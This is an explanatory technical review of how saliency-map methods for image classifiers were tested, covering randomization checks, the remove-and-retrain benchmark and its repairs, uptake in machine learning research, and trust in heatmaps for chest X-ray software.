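Passing a randomization test is weak evidence in favor of a saliency method. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when they reset the network, so all ten pass if any change counts. Ranking the methods by how much their maps change does not help much. Even under the efficient version of the test, which was built to penalize noise, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below a map of random numbers in some settings.

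## Remove and retrain: rankings no better than chance (2018 to 2019)

The randomization tests check whether a map depends on the network, but not whether the pixels it ranks highest matter. Deleting those pixels tests this more directly, but also makes the images unfamiliar to the classifier, which can lower its accuracy whichever pixels are missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this by training a new classifier on images with pixels already removed, a test they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

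All four authors worked at Google Brain. They presented an early version of the paper at a workshop in 2018, and NeurIPS published the full version in 2019. SmoothGrad, which Kim had helped to invent, did badly in the new test.

### How the test works

For each saliency method, ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
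2. In each image, replace the top t percent of pixels with the average value of their colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the result over five training runs.

The researchers set t to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The better a method is at finding the pixels that matter, the faster accuracy should fall as t grows. As controls that do not use the network, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

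They first tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example had 16 features and a label y:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here z, η and the 16 entries of ε are random numbers drawn separately for each example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. All 16 share the noise η. The researchers fitted a linear model and then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quite quickly, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

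A version with three features shows why. Let x1 = z/10 + η, x2 = 2z/10 + η and x3 = η. The third feature contains no information about z, but a linear model can use it to cancel the noise η. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best fit is close to a multiple of x2 − x3, which is about 0.2z and gives the right label almost every time. Setting x3 to its average of zero leaves 0.2z + η, which has the right sign only 56% of the time. A model retrained without x3 can use x2 − x1, which is about 0.1z, and is again right almost every time.

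### What happened on photographs

The main experiment used ImageNet and two smaller image datasets, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 estimators, most of them variants of the gradient map, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They deleted the pixels each estimator ranked highest, at five levels, and in a companion test kept only the highest-ranked pixels at the same levels. This made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five ResNet-50 networks on each.

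Random deletion did surprisingly little damage when the model was retrained. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the intact ImageNet test images correctly. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, it still classified 63.53% correctly after retraining, but only 0.5% without it. Most of the loss in the older kind of test can therefore come from the unfamiliar look of the images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so alike that a tenth of them gives a rough picture. In a 224-by-224 image, that is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71-by-71 thumbnail.

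This table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after 90% of the pixels were deleted. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient map | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
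| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradient maps | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradient maps | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Deleting the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than deleting edges or random pixels. Hooker and colleagues wrote that this held at every level of deletion and on every dataset, but in their results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on Food 101 and Birdsnap when they deleted 10% of the pixels.

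SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, made the rankings from gradient maps and integrated gradients worse. On Birdsnap, models retrained without the 90% of pixels that smoothed gradient maps ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as on intact images. Smoothing improved guided backpropagation, which then beat random deletion when 10% or 30% of pixels were removed, but not at 70% or 90%.

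SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both start from the same noisy maps M as SmoothGrad, but they do not simply average them:

SmoothGrad-Squared = average of M²

VarGrad = average of M² − (average of M)²

Suppose one pixel's gradient is 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies of an image, and another's is 1 in all four. SmoothGrad scores them 0 and 1, so it ranks the second pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 9 and 1, and VarGrad scores them 9 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give similar maps whenever the average gradient is close to zero, which seems to be the case for many images.

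The public SmoothGrad code used SmoothGrad-Squared by default, although the SmoothGrad paper does not describe it. People who ran the code with its default settings were therefore using a different method from the one in the paper, and it did much better on this test.

Some of the improvement comes from ignoring signs. The basic methods in the table rank pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a strongly negative score comes last. If four pixels have gradients of 5, −4, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the top half removes 5 and 0.2 and leaves −4. If the scores are squared first, it removes 5 and −4. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps without any averaging, the maps did slightly better than random. This matters for the headline result because Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values when they introduced the gradient map, which gives the same ranking as squaring.

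But squaring alone gave only a small gain, and the researchers could not explain the rest. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered over the image.

### A different network from the one that made the maps

ROAR measures the accuracy of a network that did not produce the maps. Hooker and colleagues recognized this but argued that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy falls after a deletion, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does not fall, either the pixels were not useful to the network or other pixels contain the same information.

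The three-feature example shows a gap in this argument. The original model's score was x2 − x3, so a faithful explanation should give x3 as much credit as x2. But a retrained model can use x1 instead of x3, so deleting x3 does not lower its accuracy, and ROAR would count the credit for x3 as a mistake. The "true" ranking in the 16-feature experiment has the same problem, because it lists only the features that contain information about the label, while the fitted model also relied on others to cancel the noise.

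Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wrote that ROAR's major limitation is its assumption that a network trained on the altered images learns the same features as the original. They cited evidence that separately trained networks of the same design do learn similar features, but accepted that this does not settle whether the assumption holds for any particular map.

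An extension of ROAR trains one network on only the top k percent of pixels and another on only the bottom k percent, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a good one gives a positive number. When pixels were ranked by the absolute value of the gradient, the result was positive for a simple fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, and about the same as random for one on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

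To check this without retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and a square patch that is the same for both labels. One is placed above the other in random order. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so they based their decisions on the digit. Their gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both the digit and the patch.

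The researchers suspected that the gradient was picking up places where a digit could have been. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. They also proved that the gradient can reflect possible positions in a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset. If an image has ten positions and the signal can appear in any of the first five, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at all five and zero at the others. That gradient shows where the signal could be, but not where it is in a given image.

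The gradient map is defensible here, because drawing a digit in the patch's block probably would change the network's score. Shah and colleagues agreed that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight. But they objected that people use these maps to find the part of an image that led to a decision, and would wrongly conclude from a BlockMNIST map that the patch had played a part.

The same maps worked much better on networks trained on images altered to fool them, a procedure called adversarial training. For these networks, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit, and the difference between top and bottom pixels was mostly positive on the real datasets. So gradient maps may score badly on ROAR partly because of how people usually train networks.

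### Redundant pixels and telltale holes

Redundancy is a problem for any test that deletes features. If two pixels contain the same information, deleting one does not lower accuracy, however heavily the network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of deletion for this reason, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of some information was gone. This works when a few features are copies of each other, but not in the extreme case that Shah and colleagues described, where every feature is negative for one class and positive for the other. No feature is more informative than any other in that case, so ROAR cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

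A more serious problem is that the positions of the deleted pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose a network is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR deletes the object. A network retrained on these images can then learn that a hole on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The researchers, at the University of Tübingen, called the effect class information leakage. They split up the information that an altered image contains about its label:

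information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image

The mask is the list of deleted positions. ROAR should measure only the information in the remaining pixels. If every deleted pixel is filled with the same flat colour, a network can work out the mask from the image. The mask then adds no information beyond the image's, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full towards the accuracy.

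To measure the effect, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network could identify, with almost no errors, which pixels in an altered image had been filled in.

They proposed filling each hole with a weighted average of its neighbours instead of a fixed colour:

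new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If a missing pixel's four direct neighbours have values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and its four diagonal neighbours have the same values, the direct neighbours contribute 0.3 and the diagonal ones 0.15, so the new value is 0.45. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer finds all the missing values together by solving a set of equations. Adding a little random noise stops a network from recognizing the pattern.

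Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in two ways, by deleting the most important pixels first and by deleting the least important first. With a good method, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. With a fixed filling colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Of the four variants of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad was the worst by one ranking and the best by the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and SmoothGrad was the best by both.

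Retraining also mattered less because the filled images look more natural. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with the fixed colour. The researchers therefore dropped retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 with ROAR.

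ROAD fixes a fault in ROAR but has its own limits. It depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. A correlation of 0.61 also leaves a good deal of disagreement. Rong and colleagues thought some of it might be legitimate, since one method could be good at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones.

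### The advantage of blurry maps

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reported ROAR results on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three runs for each setting. The results for gradient maps and integrated gradients agreed with those of Hooker and colleagues. Grad-CAM, which the original study had not included, did much better than either. Khakzar and colleagues thought this was because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and cover an object completely, while grainy maps leave bits of the object visible that a retrained network can learn from.

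If so, a method could get a good score just by being blurry. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), a workshop paper that first appeared in 2023, tested this on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. It compared two kinds of random deletion, neither of which uses the network. One deleted scattered pixels and the other deleted a single rectangle. With 90% of the area deleted, the retrained networks were 62.0% accurate after scattered deletion and 5.3% accurate after block deletion. Even at 50%, the figures were 71.0% and 28.2%.

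The researchers then took real maps and either blurred them slightly or replaced each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. Neither step uses the image or the network, so neither can add information about how the network works. Yet across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and using the highest nearby score improved it in 74. The two steps also improved scores on ROAD, in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons respectively, so ROAD's more careful way of filling the holes does not remove the advantage. Without any processing, the patchiness of a map's mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

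Song and colleagues also constructed a case where a ranking with no information about the network scores better than one with full information. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first. A faithful map marks whichever coin the network relied on, which varies, while a processed map always marks the first. Deleting the first coin always removes the information about the label, so the processed map gets the better score. The example proves that this can happen, but it depends on the fixed choice being the right coin, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

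Only part of the effect of blurring is bias. A noisy map may mark the right region but miss half the pixels in it. Blurring adds no information, but it makes the existing information easier to use, as averaging several bad measurements does. A better score after blurring could therefore reflect a better choice of pixels. This explanation does not apply to the rectangles, which contain no information about the network.

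### What "worse than random" means

A ranking unrelated to the image or the network would do about as well as random deletion. A method does consistently worse only if the pixels it leaves are more useful than average, or if the pattern of deleted pixels reveals more than a random pattern would. The basic maps therefore contain information, but not necessarily about the network, since the Sobel filter, which doesn't use the network, also did worse than random.

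The companion test, in which Hooker and colleagues kept only the top pixels, makes this clearer. They set it aside as a poor way to separate the methods, because most got similar scores. But it can be combined with the deletion results, since deleting the top 90% of pixels amounts to keeping the bottom 10%. These are the accuracies on Birdsnap, in percent:

| Ranking | Top 10% of pixels kept | Bottom 10% of pixels kept |
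|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.81 | 44.33 |
| Gradient map | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad, on gradient maps | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradient maps | 55.32 | 12.40 |

The three basic methods do much better than random when judged by the pixels they keep, but much worse when judged by the pixels they delete. The top and bottom of each ranking are about equally useful to a new network, so the rankings barely separate important pixels from unimportant ones. "No better than chance" is therefore a fair description, and "worse than random" is misleading.

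The signs of the scores probably explain part of the pattern. The bottom 10% of a signed ranking contains the pixels with the most negative scores, which may influence the network as much as those at the top. The holes probably also explain some of it, because the mask reveals where the ranked pixels were, whether they came from the top or the bottom. Neither explanation fully accounts for the gradient map's poor results, since Shah and colleagues ignored signs and still found the top pixels less useful than the bottom ones in two of their four settings.

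SmoothGrad-Squared's success also needs scrutiny, because it deletes whole objects while the random control deleted scattered pixels. Any ranking that produces large holes can easily beat that control. But accuracy was 55.32% with SmoothGrad-Squared's top pixels and only 12.40% with its bottom pixels. A blurred random ranking would not produce that gap, because its top pixels would be no more informative than its bottom ones. The method seems to find the bird, but it is less clear that it needs the network to do so. Photographers usually put the bird near the middle of the frame, so a ranking that always started from the centre might show a similar gap. Hooker and colleagues did not include that control.

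## Uptake in machine learning research, 2019 to 2026

By the end of 2019, anyone who proposed a saliency method could test it in three ways, and published results showed that some popular methods had done badly. Whether the field was slow to respond depends on whether responding means citing the tests, running them on new methods, or no longer using methods that failed. Papers from 2019 to 2026 contain many citations of the tests and a fair number of new runs, but it is much harder to find researchers who gave up a method because of a result.

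### How papers judged their own methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers on explainable AI published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a method, one in three supported it only with examples, such as a few maps that looked sensible, and one in five tested it with users. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which includes saliency maps.

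These shares are weak evidence of slow uptake. They pool seven years, and the randomization tests came out late in the fifth, so the shares mostly reflect the habits that the tests were meant to change. They also give little information about the papers that did more than show examples. A paper could fall outside the "examples only" group because it reported how often its maps covered the object, even if it didn't check whether the maps depended on the network.

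The review by Nauta and colleagues is a sign of uptake, because it uses the 2018 comparison with an edge detector to explain why looking at maps is not enough to evaluate them. By 2025, researchers had written so much about evaluating explanations that *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review, included database searches for earlier surveys and reviews. But the size of this literature is not evidence that people who invent methods follow its advice.

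### A method built to pass

Some researchers designed methods to pass the tests almost immediately. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) addressed the problem that gradient × input maps keep the outline of the image after the weights are reset. Its method computes a gradient × input map for every class. It keeps a pixel in the predicted class's map only if the pixel's score there is the highest positive or lowest negative score across all classes, and sets every other pixel to zero.

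Suppose a network recognizes a digit as a 3, and one pixel has scores of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.1 for the classes 3, 5 and 7. The pixel supports 5 more than 3, so its score for 3 is set to zero. A pixel with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 keeps its 0.5, and one with scores of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 keeps its −0.2 as evidence against a 3.

In a network with random weights, no class has an advantage, so the predicted class keeps few pixels and the map is nearly blank. Gupta and Arora give the chance that a pixel becomes zero as 1 − 1/k for k classes. Their rule keeps both the highest and lowest scores, so the share of pixels that survives should be closer to 2/k, which is a fifth for ten classes and 0.2% for a thousand. When they reset any layer of VGG-19, a classifier with a thousand classes, the map was almost blank. With only two classes and independent scores, the same reasoning leaves three-quarters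 of the pixels in place, so competition would have little effect.

They also gave a reason why the map of a trained network survives. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the entries of a gradient × input map add up to the class score. In their trained networks, the predicted class scored two to four times as high as the others, so its map has a larger total to spread over the pixels and wins more of them.

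Passing the check shows that the map depends on the weights. However, the method passes because its rule blanks the map whenever no class stands out, which doesn't show that the surviving pixels are the ones the network used. If whiskers support "cat" strongly but "lynx" slightly more, the rule deletes the whiskers from the map for "cat", even though the network might not have predicted "cat" without them. Gupta and Arora compared example maps on photographs and found their quality comparable to that of gradient × input.

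### Detectors and transformers

Later groups applied the randomization tests to other kinds of network, including object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors. They randomized the weights in stages and scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map for a random network still picked out only the object. The highest possible score was 7.

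All four methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1. The researchers concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method, and that all the methods pass.

Neither conclusion is secure. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. As Padmanabhan and colleagues noted, guided backpropagation therefore acts like the gradient map on that detector, and the gradient map had already passed the sanity checks in 2018. On Faster R-CNN, the choice of method made a large difference. A method also needed to meet only one of the six criteria to pass, and the scores came from only 15 images. According to one figure caption, Faster R-CNN fails.

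In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran the parameter randomization test on their own version of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. In their version, the class score is a sum of contributions from the individual patches, so the map can display those contributions directly. After they randomized the weights, the correlation between the new and original maps fell below 0.5. They took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

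It is a mistake to ignore the randomization tests, but also to conclude from a pass that a saliency map identifies the pixels that matter to the model. A low correlation between the maps before and after randomization shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. The gradient map, for example, passed the tests in 2018 and then ranked pixels no better than chance in the ROAR benchmark.

Jeanneret and colleagues had better evidence for their maps. Their network is designed to add up patch contributions, although the weight each patch gets still depends on the other patches. They also restored the patches of a blanked-out image in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence. Their maps scored 0.57 on this test on ImageNet, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM on the same network. The network was less accurate than a standard transformer of similar size, classifying 75.0% of ImageNet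 images correctly against 81.1%. The test covered only this design, so it is little evidence about saliency maps for ordinary vision transformers.

### Software, a checklist and the fate of guided backpropagation

The retraining test, ROAR, has a similar history. From 2019 on, researchers reran it, extended it and proposed repairs, and they were still finding faults in it in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey, calls it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" but adds that the computation required for retraining has limited it to small-scale use.

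That survey ends with a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. The items include reporting the result of at least one randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness, such as ROAR, and one of stability. The checklist recommends Quantus, a software toolkit that computes such measures, so that researchers don't have to write their own code. Two researchers proposed the checklist, and they say it is not a community standard.

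The survey also shows that test results lose detail when later papers cite them. It marks gradient × input as passing both randomization tests and cites the 2018 paper. Gupta and Arora cite the same paper for the claim that gradient × input fails, which motivated their method. Each reading has some support, because the maps changed by one measure (rank correlation with signs) but kept the outline of the image by others. A reader who sees only "pass" or "fail" cannot know this, and the checklist's worked example for an image classifier reports little more than a pass.

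*Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides the best evidence that researchers have dropped methods. Its list of the methods that the literature on convolutional image classifiers has settled on includes Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, but not guided backpropagation. This is the survey's judgement, as it did not try to count papers.

Padmanabhan and colleagues still described guided backpropagation as widely used in 2023, and applied it to detectors knowing that it had failed the sanity checks in 2018. In defence, they cited Yona and Greenfeld's revised test, which it passes. Counting the papers that run guided backpropagation would not show how many people rely on it, because its critics run it too. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, tested it in their debugging studies of 2020 and 2022.

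### Whether maps help people find faults

Those two studies tested whether maps help someone detect a defective network, a more practical question than that of the 2018 tests. Participants in the 2020 study judged classifiers of dog breeds, including a normal network. Its median rating out of 5 was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, the network that relied on backgrounds had the same median rating.

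Participants rejected a network whose top layer Adebayo and colleagues had reset, and another tested on dog breeds unfamiliar to it, but they did so because the labels were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The researchers cautioned that people know dogs and might rely more on maps in a task where they cannot tell whether a label is right.

The same study tested whether saliency maps show when a network is given a kind of picture it was not trained on. For a picture of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothes and from one trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.70, but their rank correlation was about 0.001. The two maps would look fairly similar to a person, even though their rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated.

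The experimenters planted the faults in the 2020 experiments themselves, whereas an engineer usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, around that difference. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

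To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network defective if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any signal. They then compared the maps in three situations:

- For a known signal, they checked whether the defective network's map marked the signal and nothing else.
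- For an unknown signal, they compared the maps of defective and normal networks on images without the signal. If the two look alike, someone who has only ordinary images gets no warning.
- For false alarms, they checked whether the maps of a normal network also marked the signal when it was present.

The maps picked up tags and stripes when the researchers knew to look for them, but did less well with blur. When the researchers did not know what to look for, no method detected the signal conclusively. The maps also highlighted a tag that the network was not using. A method that partly redraws the image could easily make this mistake, because a tag has sharp edges.

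A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, agreed with the measurements. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The unwarned group got no help from SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. For the warned group, only TCAV helped, and only when the signals were visible.

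This leaves the maps a narrow use, confirming a suspicion about a tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for an image that contains the tag and for the class associated with the tag. But someone who suspects the tag could paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions change, without computing a map. The researchers identified the defective networks this way.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the negative result. It proposed a score for comparing all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argued, as its subtitle says, that some explanations "may be effective". Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of detection. The maps of a defective and a normal network can differ by some measure, but an engineer usually has only one network and must notice the fault without a normal network's map for comparison.

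### Limits that apply to whole families of methods

A better method could in principle fix the problems found by experiments like these. But Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, no method that satisfies both completeness and linearity can help. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

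By the theorem, a feature's score does not limit how the model behaves near the input. For any score, and any way the output could depend on that feature in a small neighbourhood of the input, some model has both.

Integrated gradients can give an input the same score in two models that respond differently when it changes. For example, suppose two models each have a single input. Model A is f(x) = x, and model B rises as 3x until x = 1 and then falls as 4 − x. With an input of 2 and a reference of 0, both outputs go from 0 to 2, so integrated gradients gives the input a score of 2 in both models. If the input increases to 2.5, A's output rises to 2.5 and B's falls to 1.5.

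Suppose the input is a loan applicant's savings and the output is the chance of approval. The score is 2 whether or not saving more would help, so an applicant with only the score can do no better than guess whether it would.

The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so the simplest saliency map answers the applicant's question. The gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not how often trained networks behave like B. Integrated gradients is correct in both cases, because its score gives the change from the reference. The mistake is to read that score as a prediction about what happens next.

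*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem differently, as a proof that no method can combine a few desirable properties, so methods will inevitably disagree. That description better fits a later result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as neighbouring pixels. Suppose two equally accurate models differ only in that one relies on pixel P and the other on its neighbour Q. A faithful ranking puts P first for one model and Q first for the other. A stable ranking gives both models the same order, and a complete ranking does not tie the two pixels. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

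The proof takes four lines, and the researchers also checked it with the proof software Lean. How much the result matters in practice depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to explain one fixed network can give up stability without losing anything, but someone who reads the ranking as a fact about the data, or who retrains the network every month, needs it.

### Why researchers were slow to change

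One explanation is that the pictures are appealing. Nauta and colleagues found many papers that relied on examples alone, and even Gupta and Arora, who set out to meet the new standard, compared how their maps looked with how the old ones did. But participants in the 2020 study mostly ignored the maps and went by the labels. Attractive maps may therefore persuade authors and reviewers more than they change the decisions of people who use a classifier.

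Default software is a plausible reason why methods that failed the tests remain in use, though the evidence for it is thinner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that a handful of libraries support much of the empirical research, so a method that stays in those libraries stays easy to use whatever the tests found. The default in the public SmoothGrad code differed from the published method, which shows how much a default can matter. Software could also help the tests spread, now that toolkits such as Quantus offer ready-made evaluation measures.

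The lack of an agreed replacement has the most support. Nauta and colleagues and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* state that the field has no agreed way to evaluate explanations. Researchers also disagree about whether to test explanations with users. Some want these tests because explanations are for people. Others object that users prefer simple maps that match their expectations, so the tests would penalize a method for faithfully showing that a network does something odd.

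Automatic measures have not settled which attribution method to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another. A researcher who wanted to replace a method in 2020 could justify almost any candidate by choosing a suitable measure.

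The 2018 results also justified less change in practice than their reputation suggests. Gupta and Arora summarized them as showing that "widely deployed saliency methods" are independent of the data and the model, but only the two guided methods had failed outright, and critics soon disputed the test itself. Researchers who used neither guided method could defensibly continue as before based on the randomization tests, though ROAR gave users of plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps a separate reason to stop using them.

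## Uptake in medical imaging

Many people who look at saliency maps in medicine neither built nor tested the methods. Zhang, Chao and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* that radiologists often review a program's heatmap before they accept or reject its findings. Chest X-ray software from many large vendors marks the location of a finding on the image. A machine learning researcher who doubts a map can randomize the network's weights and recompute it, but a radiologist usually cannot, because vendors keep their networks secret.

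In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used a hypothetical example, CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, to illustrate saliency maps that do not depend on what a network has learned. They also pointed to a real program that used guided backpropagation to help find shadows in ultrasound images. From 2020 on, other researchers investigated whether the maps that doctors see have the same fault.

### Four criteria on chest X-rays

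Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), a group based at Massachusetts General Hospital, ran the first broad test in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two public collections of chest X-rays. In one, with 10,675 images, experts had outlined each pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). In the other, with 14,863 images, experts had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. Adebayo, who had helped invent the weight-reset test, was a co-author and helped write the code for it. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published a revised version in October 2021.

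The researchers compared eight methods: the gradient map, integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version of each, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. They set four criteria:

- Localization: the map should rank pixels inside the diseased area above pixels outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of the image that is diseased.
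- Sensitivity to weight randomization: the map should change after the cascade of resets from the 2018 paper, measured by SSIM.
- Repeatability: two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar maps.
- Reproducibility: networks of two different designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, should give similar maps.

Every criterion except the resets had an easy standard and a hard one. The easy standard for localization was the average of all the experts' outlines or boxes, which is the same picture for every patient. For repeatability and reproducibility, it was an SSIM of 0.5. The hard standard was a network trained to locate the disease. This table shows how many of the eight methods met each standard.

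| Criterion and standard | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localization, average picture | 1 | 1 |
| Localization, trained locator | 0 | 0 |
| Weight randomization | 3 | 6 |
| Repeatability, SSIM of 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeatability, trained locator | 0 | 1 |
| Reproducibility, SSIM of 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Reproducibility, trained locator | 0 | 0 |

No method met all four criteria, even by the easy standards. The average picture serves the same purpose as the edge detector did in 2018, since it depends on neither the network nor the patient. For localizing pneumonia, it scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI (0.519), while the trained locator scored 0.596. For pneumothorax, the average picture scored 0.142, XRAI 0.224 and the trained locator 0.404.

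Both versions of SmoothGrad located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained. Training made no significant difference for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

The weight randomization results look odd next to those of 2018. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed outright then, passed on both datasets, while the gradient map failed on pneumothorax. The passing threshold may explain this. A method passed if its maps before and after the reset were less alike than its maps of two different patients. Chest X-rays resemble each other, so a method that partly redraws the image will produce similar maps for different patients, which makes the test easier to pass. For example, if its maps of different patients have an SSIM of 0.50, it passes when the reset brings the SSIM down to 0.45. A noisy method with a threshold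 of 0.10 and an SSIM of 0.12 after the reset fails, although its map changed far more.

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four such criteria to X-rays of the arm, shoulder and hand. Again no method met all four. In results from an earlier conference presentation of the work, only the gradient map, integrated gradients and its SmoothGrad version passed the weight test. All three had failed that test on pneumothorax, where Grad-CAM had passed, but Grad-CAM failed on these X-rays. Because different methods passed in each study, nobody could use the two studies to choose a method that depends on the weights.

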